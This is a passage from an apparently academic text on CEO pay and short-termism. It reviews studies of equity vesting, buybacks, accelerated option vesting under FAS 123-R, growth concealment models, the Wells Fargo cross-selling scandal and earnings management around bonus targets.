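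*Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence for the theory from an externally imposed removal of limits on short selling. The theory probably matters most in booms, when opinions differ widely and shares change hands quickly. It is less useful for understanding pension and index funds that expect to hold a company for decades.

### What financial executives say they would do

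For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Most thought outsiders cared more about earnings, especially earnings per share, than about any other number, including cash flow. Seventy-eight percent would give up economic value to smooth earnings, and 80 percent would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. They preferred such cuts to accounting adjustments, even those the rules allowed.

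The 78% is the share of executives who would sacrifice value for smooth earnings, though later papers often quote it as the share who would do so to hit a target. It doesn't measure how much value they would give up, so delaying a hire by three weeks and closing a laboratory would both count.

The preference for real cuts over accounting choices may partly reflect when the survey was done. It went out in late 2003, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. This was soon after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, when admitting to a postponed project was much easier than admitting to creative bookkeeping. The answers also come only from people who chose to respond, and they concern what respondents would do, which can differ from what they have done.

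A later survey by an overlapping team gave a much lower figure. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2012), in *Earnings Quality*, surveyed 169 finance chiefs of public companies, who estimated that about 20% of firms manage earnings. Both numbers can be right, since many more people may be willing to do something than need to do it in a given year. Neither survey shows that pay is the reason, because an executive might also want smooth earnings to keep her job or avoid an unpleasant conference call.

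### Why vesting dates make a useful test

To find out whether pay is the reason, researchers need CEOs whose concern for the current share price changes for reasons unrelated to their companies' prospects. A CEO's total shareholding doesn't measure this concern well because it includes shares she will keep for years. In Stein's model, only the shares she is about to sell tempt her to raise the current price even if that reduces the company's long-run value. Her actual sales are also a bad measure, because if she learns that the company's prospects have worsened, she may both sell shares and cut investment. The sales and the cuts would then occur together even though neither caused the other.

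Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, instead used the value of shares and options due to vest in each quarter. The board usually set those dates several years earlier, so this quarter's news can't have influenced them. The CEO knows the dates in advance and can plan around them. When shares vest, she tends to sell some to spread her risk or pay the tax bill. Newly vested shares also let her sell without falling below any minimum holding her company requires.

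Edmans and colleagues built the measure for 2006 to 2010 from a database covering about 3,000 American companies. New disclosure rules in 2006 required companies to report each grant separately. The final sample has 26,724 observations, each covering one CEO at one company for one quarter. On average, $785,000 of equity vested in a quarter, but none vested in 62% of quarters. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the CEO sold about $140,000 more in the same quarter, a rise of 16% over the average.

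The comparison is mainly between quarters at the same company. It tests whether investment grows less when a lot of the CEO's equity vests than when little does, after allowing for the company's size, profitability and investment opportunities, and the rest of the CEO's pay.

### Smaller investments in vesting quarters

Investment grows more slowly when more of a CEO's equity vests. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity was associated with a yearly fall of 0.2% of total assets in the growth of research and net capital spending, which is about 11% of the average investment rate, or $1.8 million a year at the median company. The effect is modest, as expected if boards would notice a large cut and CEOs hold far more unvested equity than vests in any one quarter (about $5.7 million on average).

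The true effect of vesting could also be larger than this, because Edmans and colleagues could measure only spending that companies report. Stein's model predicts the worst cuts in things that companies don't report, such as customer service.

The CEOs also seem to have tried to raise the share price before selling. In vesting quarters, analysts raised their earnings forecasts and companies issued more good news about coming earnings. On average, the share price rose 2.5% around such an announcement, and CEOs sold about $958,000 of shares within 20 trading days of one, for a gain of roughly $24,000. That is a small amount for someone who earns millions, but Edmans and colleagues argue that it could still influence a CEO's decisions about the company. They point out that directors attend more board meetings when the fee is higher, even though it averages only about $1,000.

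The cuts could have an innocent explanation. CEOs may usually overspend, and an approaching sale of their shares may lead them to drop projects that weren't worth funding. Or boards may schedule vesting for quarters when they expect fewer investment opportunities.

The timing explanation is the weaker one. It requires boards to forecast, years ahead, the quarter in which opportunities will decline, and the result holds when the measure includes only grants at least two years old. The overspending explanation is harder to dismiss. If CEOs were cutting waste in general, other costs should have fallen relative to sales, and they didn't. The link was also much weaker at companies where large institutions held more of the shares. This fits Stein's mechanism, which depends on investors not seeing what the CEO does, because large institutions have more reason to study a company closely. But these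 tests are indirect, because the data show how much companies invested and not which projects they dropped or what those projects would have earned.

Companies made up some of the lost investment over the next three quarters, which suggests that CEOs often postponed projects instead of cancelling them. Postponing a good project by a few months costs much less than cancelling it, so the $1.8 million does not measure the damage to shareholders.

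Seasonal habits are another possible explanation. Among companies that granted restricted shares more than once after 2006, 83% had repeat grants in the same month, so shares tend to vest in the same quarter each year. The main comparisons allow for seasonal swings that all companies share, but not for those specific to one company. A company that always grants shares in the spring and invests less then would show the same dip and recovery even if its CEO ignored her vesting dates.

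### Buybacks and acquisitions

Share prices are more useful for judging buybacks and acquisitions than for judging investment cuts. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which helps the remaining shareholders if the shares are cheap and hurts them if the shares are expensive. The later share price shows whether the shares were cheap or expensive when the company bought them. Companies also use buybacks to reach earnings-per-share targets. An acquisition has a clear announcement date and can be big enough to noticeably change the company's value.

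Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, extended the vesting data to 2015 and examined both buybacks and acquisitions. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a buyback in a quarter rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 37.5%, and the chance of an acquisition rose by 0.6 points, from 15.8%. They also cite an independent study by Moore (2018) that confirmed the link between vesting and buybacks.

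They then compared share returns with the market's. The figures below show how much higher or lower the yearly return was for each additional standard deviation of vesting equity.

| Period | After a buyback | After an acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| The two quarters around the event | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year afterwards | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year | −0.75% | −0.37% (not statistically significant) |
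| Third year | No significant difference | −0.73% |
| Fourth year | No significant difference | −0.62% |

When a company buys a business for more than the fair value of its identifiable assets, it records the difference as goodwill, which it must write down if the business disappoints. Write-downs over the four years after an acquisition averaged 16.76% of the price paid, and they were 0.93 percentage points higher when the CEO had one standard deviation more vesting equity, so some of these CEOs probably overpaid.

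Edmans and colleagues describe a suspicious case at Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013, the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust lawsuit, which forced Bazaarvoice to sell PowerReviews, and the price fell below $7. Executives had written to each other that the deal would leave them with "literally, no other competitors", so they had good reason to expect trouble with regulators, a risk outside analysts hadn't raised.

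The buybacks in this sample seem to have done much less harm than the lower returns that followed suggest. The average company was worth about $5 billion, and those that bought back shares spent about 0.95% of their market value in a quarter, or roughly $48 million. Returns 1.9% lower over two years come to about $93 million for the whole company, but only about $0.9 million on the money spent on the buyback. Buying back 1% of a company's shares is unlikely to reduce its value by 2%, so it looks as if these CEOs bought when the shares were expensive.

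CEOs' own trading supports this reading. They sold about twice as much stock in the two days after a buyback announcement as in the two days before, 0.011% of the company against 0.005%. A CEO who thought the shares were undervalued would have little reason to sell her own. But many companies ban executives from trading before results come out, and if they announce buybacks with their results, the end of the ban would explain part of the increase.

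The pattern of returns is also harder to interpret because the study values vesting equity at the share price at the end of the previous quarter, and the first period in the table begins at the start of that quarter. A price rise during those three months therefore increases both the return and the dollar value of the vesting equity, even if the CEO does nothing. In comparisons within one company, returns also tend to be weaker after the share price has been high by that company's standards. Edmans and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they recalculated the options as though their exercise price equalled the current share price, but this removes only part of the price's influence.

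Some separate evidence supports the initial rise after an acquisition. The return over the three days around the announcement was 0.15% higher for each standard-deviation increase in vesting equity, and a window that short avoids the overlap. The summary of the published journal version, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), still reports the write-downs and the lower returns in the two to three years after buybacks and the four years after acquisitions, but it no longer mentions higher initial returns.

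If the later returns really are lower, Stein's model doesn't fully explain them, because investors in the model allow for what managers do, so nobody could predict poor returns from a vesting schedule. The 2019 draft suggests that real investors overlook vesting because the information is scattered through company filings and takes effort to assemble. Shareholders would then lose when the CEO makes a bad acquisition, and again when they buy at a price that doesn't yet reflect it.

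### Options that vested early

A change in accounting rules came close to a natural experiment, because it led some companies to let options vest years ahead of schedule. Until the mid-2000s, American companies didn't have to count most stock options as an expense. FAS 123-R, a standard adopted in December 2004, required them to, including options already granted but not yet vested. A company could avoid the charge for those by letting them all vest before the standard took effect. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did so and found that the CEOs' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

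*Accelerated vesting of employee stock options in anticipation of FAS 123-R* (Choudhary, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam, 2009) found that companies were more likely to choose early vesting if they had fewer large shareholders and if their top five officers held more of the options. Poorly supervised CEOs might have cut investment even without early vesting, so comparing these companies with all the others would prove little.

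Ladika and Sautner instead compared companies by the month their fiscal year ended. The standard applied to each company from its first fiscal year starting after June 15, 2005. Companies with years ending between June and December had to comply first and mostly made their options vest in 2005, while those with years ending between January and May could wait until 2006. Most companies had chosen their fiscal year long before, for reasons unrelated to options. If early vesting causes investment cuts, each group should cut investment in the year it had to act.

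They found that total investment fell by $14 million at the median company that brought vesting forward, through cuts in both capital spending and research. CEOs whose horizons had shortened more made bigger cuts. The companies soon reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the next year, the CEOs exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they got.

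In an earlier draft, Ladika and Sautner (2014) found no difference in investment between the two groups before the new standard, so a lasting gap between companies with different fiscal years is unlikely to explain the later difference. The investment cuts occurred only in industries with little competition, and mostly at companies that few analysts followed. Both results fit the idea that CEOs cut investment where they face little pressure not to. Ladika and Sautner also point out that their method estimates the effect only for companies whose decision to let options vest early depended on the compliance date. Companies that would never have let options vest early might have behaved differently.

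This test is stronger than the one based on ordinary vesting dates, because seasonal habits can't explain a change that happened once. But early vesting also encouraged CEOs to leave, because they lost fewer options by doing so. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found that voluntary CEO departures rose from 5% to 21% at companies that vested options early. Some of the investment cuts may have come from CEOs on their way out, or from successors who disliked the projects they inherited. A CEO who plans to leave soon also has a high *w* in Stein's sense, so departures are only partly a separate explanation for the cuts.

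The temporary rise in share prices is weaker evidence. Choudhary and colleagues found that returns were negative just before the new vesting dates and positive just after, and suspected that some companies had picked the date in hindsight. Picking a low point this way would produce a price rise whether or not anyone cut investment.

The accounting charge itself is a harder problem. Even companies that let all their old options vest had to start counting new ones as an expense, and those with the earlier compliance date had to start sooner. A CEO who expected this to lower reported earnings might cut research to compensate, without considering her own shares. Checks on earlier years can't rule this out, because the pressure began with the new standard.

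She would have had reason to worry, because Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner (2018) found in *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets* that analysts and investors lowered their valuations of companies whose earnings fell because of the standard. Underlying profitability hadn't changed, and footnotes had already disclosed the cost of the options, so fully rational investors would have ignored the drop. When investors do react, *k* is higher than the state of the business justifies, and a CEO about to sell has more to gain from inflating earnings than she would in Stein's efficient market.

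## Growth as the measure, and the hiding of a slowdown

A share price depends on how fast investors expect a company's payouts to grow, as well as on what it pays now. If a company will pay a dividend of *D* per share next year, and the dividend then grows at a constant rate *g* forever, the present value of all the dividends is

price = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

where *r* is again the yearly return investors demand. With *D* = $1, *r* = 10% and *g* = 6%, the price is $25. If investors cut their growth forecast to 3%, the price falls to $14.29, a drop of 43%, although next year's dividend is still $1. Fast growers have the most to lose. One percentage point less growth takes 20% off the price of a company growing at 6%, and 11% off one growing at 2%.

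Growth also has to slow eventually. A company that makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows 15% a year while the economy grows 4% would be as big as the whole economy in about 69 years. An executive whose pay depends on growth, or on a share price set by investors who expect it, will therefore have to report bad news at some point even if she does her job perfectly.

The 43% overstates the loss from a slowdown, because a company with fewer projects to fund can pay out more cash. Suppose a company has $100 million of capital and earns 15% a year on it after replacing worn-out equipment. At 6% growth it reinvests $6 million, pays out $9 million and is worth $225 million. At 3% it reinvests $3 million, pays out $12 million and is worth $171 million, or 24% less. If it earned only 10% on its capital, the return investors demand, it would be worth $100 million at either growth rate. Growth adds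 value only when new investments earn more than *r*, but a growth target rewards an executive whether or not they do.

### A slowdown that only the manager sees

Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi, in *Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives* (2010), ask what a CEO paid in shares does when she learns before anyone else that growth has slowed. The company in their model earns 16% on its capital up to a limit that depends on its opportunities, and nothing on capital beyond that. The limit grows by 7% a year until a random date, and by 1% a year afterward. The fast growth lasts 15 years on average if the CEO works hard, and two if she doesn't. Working hard is as unpleasant to her as losing 5% of her pay.

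Investors can see the company's dividends but not its capital or investments. As long as dividends rise by 7% a year, investors can't tell whether growth has slowed. If dividends grow at any other rate, investors investigate, and the CEO loses her job if she has hidden a slowdown. She gets a fixed number of shares each year and sells them immediately.

Suppose the slowdown comes when the company has $100 million of capital. Until then it earned $16 million a year, invested $8 million and paid out $8 million. It now needs to invest only $2 million, so an honest CEO would raise the dividend to $14 million. The company's value would still fall by 28%, from $278 million to $200 million, and her pay would fall by the same percentage.

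If she hides the slowdown, she has too much cash at first. Investors expect a dividend of about $8 million, which leaves roughly $6 million a year that she has no good way to invest and can't pay out without revealing the slowdown. She stores this cash by putting it into projects that lose money. In the model, this useless capital builds up for about nine years and reaches roughly $30 million.

The dividend keeps rising by 7% a year while good opportunities grow by only 1%, so she starts to run the store down. After about 16 years the store is gone, and she has to give up profitable projects to keep the dividend rising. About a year later the company is paying out $27 million a year while earning $17 million, and has reached the minimum capital it needs to operate. It can't pay the next dividend, investors learn the truth, and the share price falls by 59%.

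Few real CEOs stay in the job for 17 years, and real investors see more than dividends. Benmelech and colleagues concede that their assumption about what investors see is extreme. They point out that profits also fluctuate, so a CEO could blame a poor year on bad luck, which would make hiding the slowdown easier. A CEO who expects to retire before the crash would have even more reason to hide it.

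### Effort and concealment

With these numbers, a CEO whose investors trust her gains 84% more from hiding the slowdown than from disclosing it. If investors expect her to hide it, they mark the shares down in advance, but she still gains about 7% more by hiding it. As in Stein's model, suspicion doesn't remove the temptation. But Stein's investors could work out how much each manager had inflated earnings, whereas investors here can't tell a company that is still growing from one that is hiding a slowdown. They therefore undervalue the growing company and overvalue the one that has slowed.

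The same shares also give the CEO a reason to work hard, because a longer period of growth raises the price at which she sells. The table compares the results for a company that starts with $100 million of capital.

| Pay | What the CEO does | Company's value at the start | Average price fall when the slowdown comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Works hard, hides the slowdown | $265 million | 59% |
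| Flat salary | Takes it easy, discloses | $212 million | 6% |
| Ideal contract | Works hard, discloses | $278 million | 28% |

Shareholders who can't get the ideal contract are better off with share pay, even though it ends in a crash. On these figures, a flat salary would be better only if growth under a CEO who took it easy lasted about 12 years on average, instead of two. A crash therefore doesn't prove that the board chose the wrong kind of pay. But the comparison counts only what shareholders receive and leaves out fines, lawsuits and harm to anyone else.

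Hiding a slowdown does more damage at companies that were growing faster. The crash is 51% if growth was 6% before the slowdown, and 79% if it was 10%. Benmelech and colleagues therefore advise high-growth companies to use little stock in executive pay, although such companies have often used a lot.

### Paying for bad news

A CEO paid in shares loses money if she discloses a slowdown, and several common changes to the contract don't help. Longer vesting makes no difference once she has been in the job for a while, because some of her older shares vest every year and their value depends on that year's price. Options make the problem worse, since a fall in the price can leave them worthless. A clawback, a rule that lets the company recover pay already awarded, can also discourage disclosure if a fall in the share price triggers it, because disclosure causes such a fall. The company could hold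 back the cash value of her shares and cancel it if she turned out to have hidden a slowdown, but in the base case it would have to hold the money for about 11.8 years.

Benmelech and colleagues propose paying the CEO in shares plus a bonus that rises when she reveals that growth has slowed. In the model, the company can provide this bonus by tying part of her pay to the cash it pays out, which jumps from $8 million to $14 million when an honest CEO stops investing in growth. With a 30% weight on shares, disclosure raises her yearly pay by about 22%, instead of cutting it by 28%. She still needs some shares, because the bonus alone would give her a reason to let growth end early. Benmelech and colleagues compare the bonus to a golden parachute, a large payment to an executive who leaves.

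In their model, which used assumed values rather than data from real companies, the weight on shares had to stay below 40% for most companies. Because this is a weight in a formula, it is only roughly comparable with the 73% of CEO pay that large companies now give as long-term incentives. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many fast-growing companies exceed that limit, if the model is roughly right.

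In practice, a board would also have to decide whether growth had slowed or the CEO just wanted the bonus and an easier target. Benmelech and colleagues derive the ideal contract by assuming that the CEO announces a slowdown only when one has happened.

### Companies that can't justify their share price

Michael Jensen once thought that managers cared too little about the share price, but he later worried about what they do when it is too high. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), he considers companies whose shares trade at twice their underlying value or more. By definition, such a company can't perform well enough to justify its price, except by luck. When its managers run out of good projects, they turn to bad ones that look like growth. They buy other companies with their inflated shares, overspend on new ventures and may eventually falsify the accounts.

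In the Benmelech model, the shares become overvalued because the CEO hides the slowdown, whereas Jensen's CEO may have done nothing to cause the overvaluation. Once the shares are overvalued, the two accounts are much the same. The more shares she holds, the more she gains from keeping up the pretence, and Jensen compares share pay in this situation to "throwing gasoline on a fire". He puts more emphasis on her fear of being replaced, since a CEO who told her board that the shares were too expensive could expect it to look for someone more optimistic.

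Jensen's main example is the energy company Enron. At its peak, the market valued it at $70 billion, but Jensen guesses it was worth about $30 billion. The other $40 billion would have disappeared anyway, but in trying to defend it, Enron's managers destroyed the $30 billion as well. If his guess is about right, honesty would have saved a viable business.

Jensen's estimate for Nortel, a telecom equipment maker, shows how hard such losses are to measure. Nortel spent more than $33 billion on 19 companies between 1997 and 2001, often paying in its own shares, and later closed down most of what it had bought. Jensen puts the loss to people who held Nortel shares throughout at $44.5 billion. That includes the 12% a year he thinks they should have earned, and the fall in the share price accounts for only about $19 billion. The telecom industry also collapsed in those years, so Nortel would probably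 have lost a lot of value even without the acquisitions.

Jensen wanted managers to talk down a share price that was getting too high, as the investor Warren Buffett has done at his own company. He also suggested that boards regularly consult short sellers, who have looked for reasons to think the shares are overpriced. But he admitted he had no satisfactory solution, and didn't believe pay alone could provide one. A bonus for bad news would at least reduce what a CEO would lose by following Jensen's advice.

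### Wells Fargo's cross-selling targets

For more than 15 years, the American bank Wells Fargo told investors that its strength was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It measured cross-selling by the number of accounts and products per household at its retail arm, the Community Bank. The measure made some sense, since a family with a checking account, a mortgage and a credit card at one bank is likely to bring in more revenue than a family with only a checking account. The ratio was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

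When Wells Fargo settled with the government in 2020, it admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* that cross-sell growth affected the pay of some executives. One of them was the head of the Community Bank, a job Carrie Tolstedt held from 2007 to 2016. The statement doesn't specify how much of their pay depended on cross-sell growth.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes the incentives for employees lower in the bank. Sales generally made up 20 to 25% of the bonus requirements for regional presidents and a third for district managers. In early 2012, a branch banker could earn about $250 a quarter for nine qualifying sales a day and $800 for 13. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (2019) reports that bonuses could reach 15 to 20% of a personal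 banker's salary, and that if a branch missed its daily target, managers added the shortfall to the next day's.

By about 2010, employees in various parts of the Community Bank thought the sales plans were far too high to meet by selling products customers wanted. Many customers already had the basic products, and new regulations had made some accounts less profitable. But Tolstedt's team raised the plans nearly every year until 2013, expecting only about half of the regions to meet them.

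Each year's plan also started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody needed. Suppose a branch can make 1,000 genuine sales a year, and its target starts at 1,000 and rises by 10% a year. To meet the target, it needs 100 worthless sales in the second year, 210 in the third and 331 in the fourth.

Employees opened accounts and ordered cards without customers' permission, forged signatures, and signed up friends and relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. The bank tried to improve quality by checking whether new accounts had money in them, so some employees moved customers' money into them. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts where this might have happened. Some employees also changed customers' phone numbers so that the bank couldn't call them for satisfaction surveys. A second measure corrected the incentive in the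 earlier research-and-selling example, but that works only if the second measure is hard to fake.

The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for such practices between January 2011 and March 2016. When the CEO, John Stumpf, learned in 2013 that it was firing about 1% of the Community Bank's workforce each year for this, he took it as a sign that the other 99% were behaving properly.

### How executives hid the slowdown

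The Community Bank made growth look better than it was by changing what it counted. During 2013 it added existing international money-transfer accounts to its cross-sell ratio without telling investors. The ratio rose by 0.11 that year, and the bank told investors it had achieved record cross-selling. Of that rise, 0.04 came from the added accounts and 0.07 from products that customers hadn't used for at least a year.

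At an investor event in May 2014, someone asked why growth in the ratio had slowed. The head of the Community Bank gave harmless explanations and didn't mention that the bank's efforts to stop misconduct had reduced sales. Her team later developed a version that counted only products in use, and found that up to 10% of the products in the published ratio had been idle for a year. The bank never released the new version, partly because she and others feared questions about its past sales practices.

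The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, went further in its *Complaint* (2020) against Tolstedt. It alleged that, with her knowledge and approval, the Community Bank sometimes delayed removing unused accounts until something else was about to raise the ratio. It also alleged that she sold more than $11.8 million of Wells Fargo shares in November 2014, while investors still didn't know how many of the products were unused.

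The scale of the misconduct became public in September 2016, when the bank settled with two federal agencies and the city of Los Angeles. Three drops in its share price reduced its market value by about $7.8 billion. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to the Justice Department and the SEC, including $500 million for misleading investors (SEC, *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors*, 2020). Stumpf paid a $2.5 million penalty (SEC, 2020), and Tolstedt agreed to pay $3 million to settle her case (SEC, 2023). The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay, and the bank abolished product sales goals for its branches.

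### Where the case fits the model

Wells Fargo resembles the Benmelech model in how its executives treated investors. Some of them knew that growth was slowing for reasons investors couldn't see, and they kept the figures rising with accounts that were worthless or cost the bank money. Their strong incentives may also have produced real effort. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, alleged in its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* that the sales model was highly profitable because sales pressure also led to more legitimate sales.

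The crash was far smaller than in the model. The $7.8 billion loss was about 3% of the bank's value, which was then around $250 billion. Wells Fargo didn't run out of cash either, because the fake accounts were a small part of a profitable business. The larger harm was to its customers and its reputation, which the model doesn't include.

The fake accounts don't seem to have raised the published ratio by much. The Wells Fargo directors' consultants removed unfunded accounts, possible cases of simulated funding and possibly unauthorised credit cards, and the ratio never fell by more than 0.04. But their adjustment covered only some products and left out unused debit cards, which could stay in the count for up to four years. Even a small change in the ratio can matter a lot when investors are watching its growth. In 2013, 0.04 was more than a third of the ratio's increase, although it was less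 than 1% of the ratio itself.

The model has one decision-maker, who holds shares and knows the truth. At Wells Fargo, thousands of branch employees did the cheating, and those the bank caught blamed pressure from their managers much more often than their bonuses. They had reason to prefer that excuse, but the directors found other evidence of the pressure. Many employees feared losing their jobs if they missed their targets, which is closer to Jensen's account of fear than to an explanation based on share pay. A better executive contract might have led to lower targets, but it wouldn't by itself have stopped a district manager from calling branches several times a day to ask about sales.

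It is also unclear how much Stumpf knew, or wanted to know. He wrote in May 2015 that the problem was "not systemic", and the directors describe him as an optimist who refused to believe that the sales model was seriously flawed. If he didn't think the problem was serious, a bonus for revealing bad news would not have led him to reveal it.

Several regional leaders believed that the targets were too high and were producing junk accounts, and they told Tolstedt and her team so. The team generally took this as an attempt to negotiate easier targets. A board that offered a bonus for bad news would also have to decide whether the news was sincere, and would have more reason to be suspicious because the person reporting the news would be paid for it.

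## Bonus targets, earnings per share and misreporting

Executives' annual bonuses have steps, much like those of Wells Fargo's branch bankers. *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation* (Bonham, 2019) describes the usual pattern. An executive gets no bonus if performance is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the bonus rises with performance, often until it reaches a cap. The target, the result that earns the standard bonus, lies somewhere in the range where the bonus is rising.

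### What each part of the schedule rewards

Suppose a CEO gets no bonus if profit is below a threshold of $90 million, $500,000 at the threshold, $1 million at the target of $100 million, and $1.5 million at the cap of $120 million, with the bonus rising in a straight line between these points. If profit is $89 million, one more million earns her $500,000. Each extra million earns her $50,000 between the threshold and the target, $25,000 between the target and the cap, and nothing above the cap. The owners gain about the same from an extra million at any of these levels.

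Now suppose she can move up to $10 million of profit between this year and next without changing the total. The table shows her best choice in four situations.

| Profit before shifting (this year, next year) | Profit she reports | Two-year bonus without shifting | Two-year bonus with shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75m, $95m | $65m, $105m | $0.75m | $1.125m |
| $88m, $100m | $90m, $98m | $1.0m | $1.4m |
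| $95m, $105m | $100m, $100m | $1.875m | $2.0m |
| $130m, $95m | $120m, $105m | $2.25m | $2.625m |

In the first row she can't reach the threshold this year, so she moves profit into next year and makes this year's result even worse, which accountants call taking a bath. In the second row she brings profit forward from next year to get over the threshold. In the third row the reward for extra profit halves above the target, so two average years pay better than a poor one and a good one. In the last row she has already hit the cap, so she saves the surplus for later.

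If an executive's bonus rose with profit in a straight line from zero, with no threshold or cap, shifting profit between years would not change her total bonus. She would have no reason to care which year the profit fell in, unless she expected to leave. The problem from the research-and-selling example would remain, because her bonus would still depend on profit.

### Healy's bonus contracts

Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, used this reasoning to explain why earlier studies of bonuses and accounting had disagreed. The researchers had assumed that a bonus always makes managers want to report more profit. Healy read the bonus contracts of 94 of the 250 largest American industrial companies, covering 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. Standard Oil of California, for example, could set aside for bonuses 2% of its income above 6% of its capital.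 In about 30% of the company-years, the contract also capped the amount set aside.

He looked for the shifting in accruals, the difference between reported earnings and cash from operations. Managers can use inventory, for example, to change accruals. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $100 million and sells 10 million units a year. If it makes 10 million units, all $100 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 12.5 million, a fifth of the fixed cost stays on the balance sheet with the unsold goods, and profit rises by $20 million. That $20 million counts against profit later, when the company sells the goods or writes them off.

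Inventory accruals raised earnings in 80% of company-years in the middle range, where higher profit meant a bigger bonus. They did so in 59% of company-years where earnings were below the lower limit and 69% where cash flow was above the upper limit. Total accruals were also lower on average outside the middle range.

Healy admitted that his method creates part of this pattern. He put a company in the bottom group if its reported earnings were below the limit, and reported earnings include accruals. A company with large negative accruals for innocent reasons was therefore more likely to be in that group. A surge in demand could produce the result at the top, because it reduces inventory and brings in cash at the same time.

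His better test compared companies with similar cash flows, some with an upper limit in their plan and some without. He split the companies that had exceeded their limit into ten groups by cash flow, and in nine of them accruals were lower than at similar companies with no limit. Accruals were higher in nine groups out of ten among companies that had a limit but hadn't reached it. The theory predicts this, since profit deferred in one year has to be reported in another. But companies didn't change their formal accounting methods as the theory predicted, perhaps because switching depreciation methods every year would attract attention.

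The evidence that managers take a bath has held up less well. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* reports that in 1995 Holthausen and colleagues could not replicate all of Healy's findings, and Gaver and colleagues found the opposite, that managers below the threshold seemed to be raising reported earnings. A manager who fears losing her job in a bad year has a reason to raise them whatever her bonus plan pays.

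### Landing just above the goal

Healy had to infer manipulation from accruals, but later researchers could compare results directly with the goal. If nobody manipulates earnings, about as many companies should miss a goal by a penny as beat it by a penny. Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017), in *Compensation goals and firm performance*, found that many more companies narrowly beat their goals than narrowly miss them.

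In the 2016 draft, Bennett and colleagues started from pay data on the 750 largest American companies and kept CEO awards that depended on a stated level or growth rate of earnings, sales or profit. That left 5,810 awards at 974 companies, mostly from 2006 to 2012. Nearly half used earnings per share (EPS), which is net profit divided by the number of shares.

To measure the excess, they repeatedly drew 50 results at random and counted those in a very narrow band on each side of the target. On average, the band above held 0.45 more results than the band below. That is a large difference for a band this narrow, which would hold only about one of the 50 if results were spread evenly through the middle half of the distribution. The difference was 0.87 for EPS targets, 0.31 for sales and 0.07 for profit.

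Some contracts give executives an obvious reason to reach a profit target. In its 2012 fiscal year, the bookseller Barnes & Noble paid 62.5% of one part of the bonus for reaching between 75% and 100% of a profit target, and all of it for reaching the target. The dollar of profit that met the target therefore raised that part of the bonus by 60%. But most awards in the sample have no jump at the target, only a change of slope, so the bonus can't fully explain efforts to reach it.

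Bennett and colleagues found two other reasons for CEOs to aim just above a bonus target. First, boards raise the next year's target after a good year, so a CEO who beats the target by a lot makes her next bonus harder to earn. Companies that just beat their target were 8.8% more likely to meet the next one. Second, CEOs who missed their target were more likely to be forced out. Their yearly chance was 1.5 percentage points higher, more than double the normal rate, though this finding rests on only 31 forced departures.

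Honest effort could also explain the bunching. A CEO who is slightly behind her target in November may work harder, which the owners would welcome. The pattern across contracts fits manipulation somewhat better, though. Results bunched more when the award depended on one measure, which is easier to hit narrowly than two at once. They didn't bunch at all when the goal was a rank among competitors, whose results the CEO doesn't know until it is too late to adjust her own. But that also fits honest effort, because she can't tell in November whether she is slightly behind.

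The accounts offer more direct evidence. Companies that just beat an EPS goal had higher abnormal accruals and smaller increases in research spending than those that just missed. Companies that just beat a profit goal had smaller increases in overheads (selling, general and administrative costs, which include advertising). *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance*, a summary of the published version by Gopalan, one of the paper's four authors, instead links the lower research spending to profit goals. It is therefore safer to conclude that companies use both accounting and spending cuts than to say which cut goes with which goal.

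Because companies and their managers help choose the goals, Bennett and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons as proof of cause. They also do not measure what the cuts cost the company. They argue that repeated cuts of this kind harm shareholders in the long run, according to WashU's *Research reveals the dark side of CEO incentive-based pay* (2016). That is plausible, but a company that skips one advertising campaign to earn an extra cent a share may lose very little.

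### How a buyback raises earnings per share

A CEO paid on EPS can also raise it by reducing the number of shares. Suppose a company earns $100 million and has 100 million shares trading at $20, so its EPS is $1.00. It borrows $200 million at an after-tax cost of 4% and buys back 10 million shares. Interest takes $8 million from profit, and

EPS = ($100m − $8m)/90m = $1.02

The company makes and sells exactly what it did before. The new debt lowers the total value of its shares from $2 billion to $1.8 billion, which is still $20 for each of the 90 million left. The remaining shareholders own a slightly larger part of the company, but they are no richer because it has more debt.

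For the general condition, let the company buy back a fraction *x* of its shares at price *P*, with money that costs *i* a year after tax. Then

new EPS = (EPS − *i* × *x* × *P*)/(1 − *x*)

which is higher than the old EPS whenever

*i* < EPS/*P*

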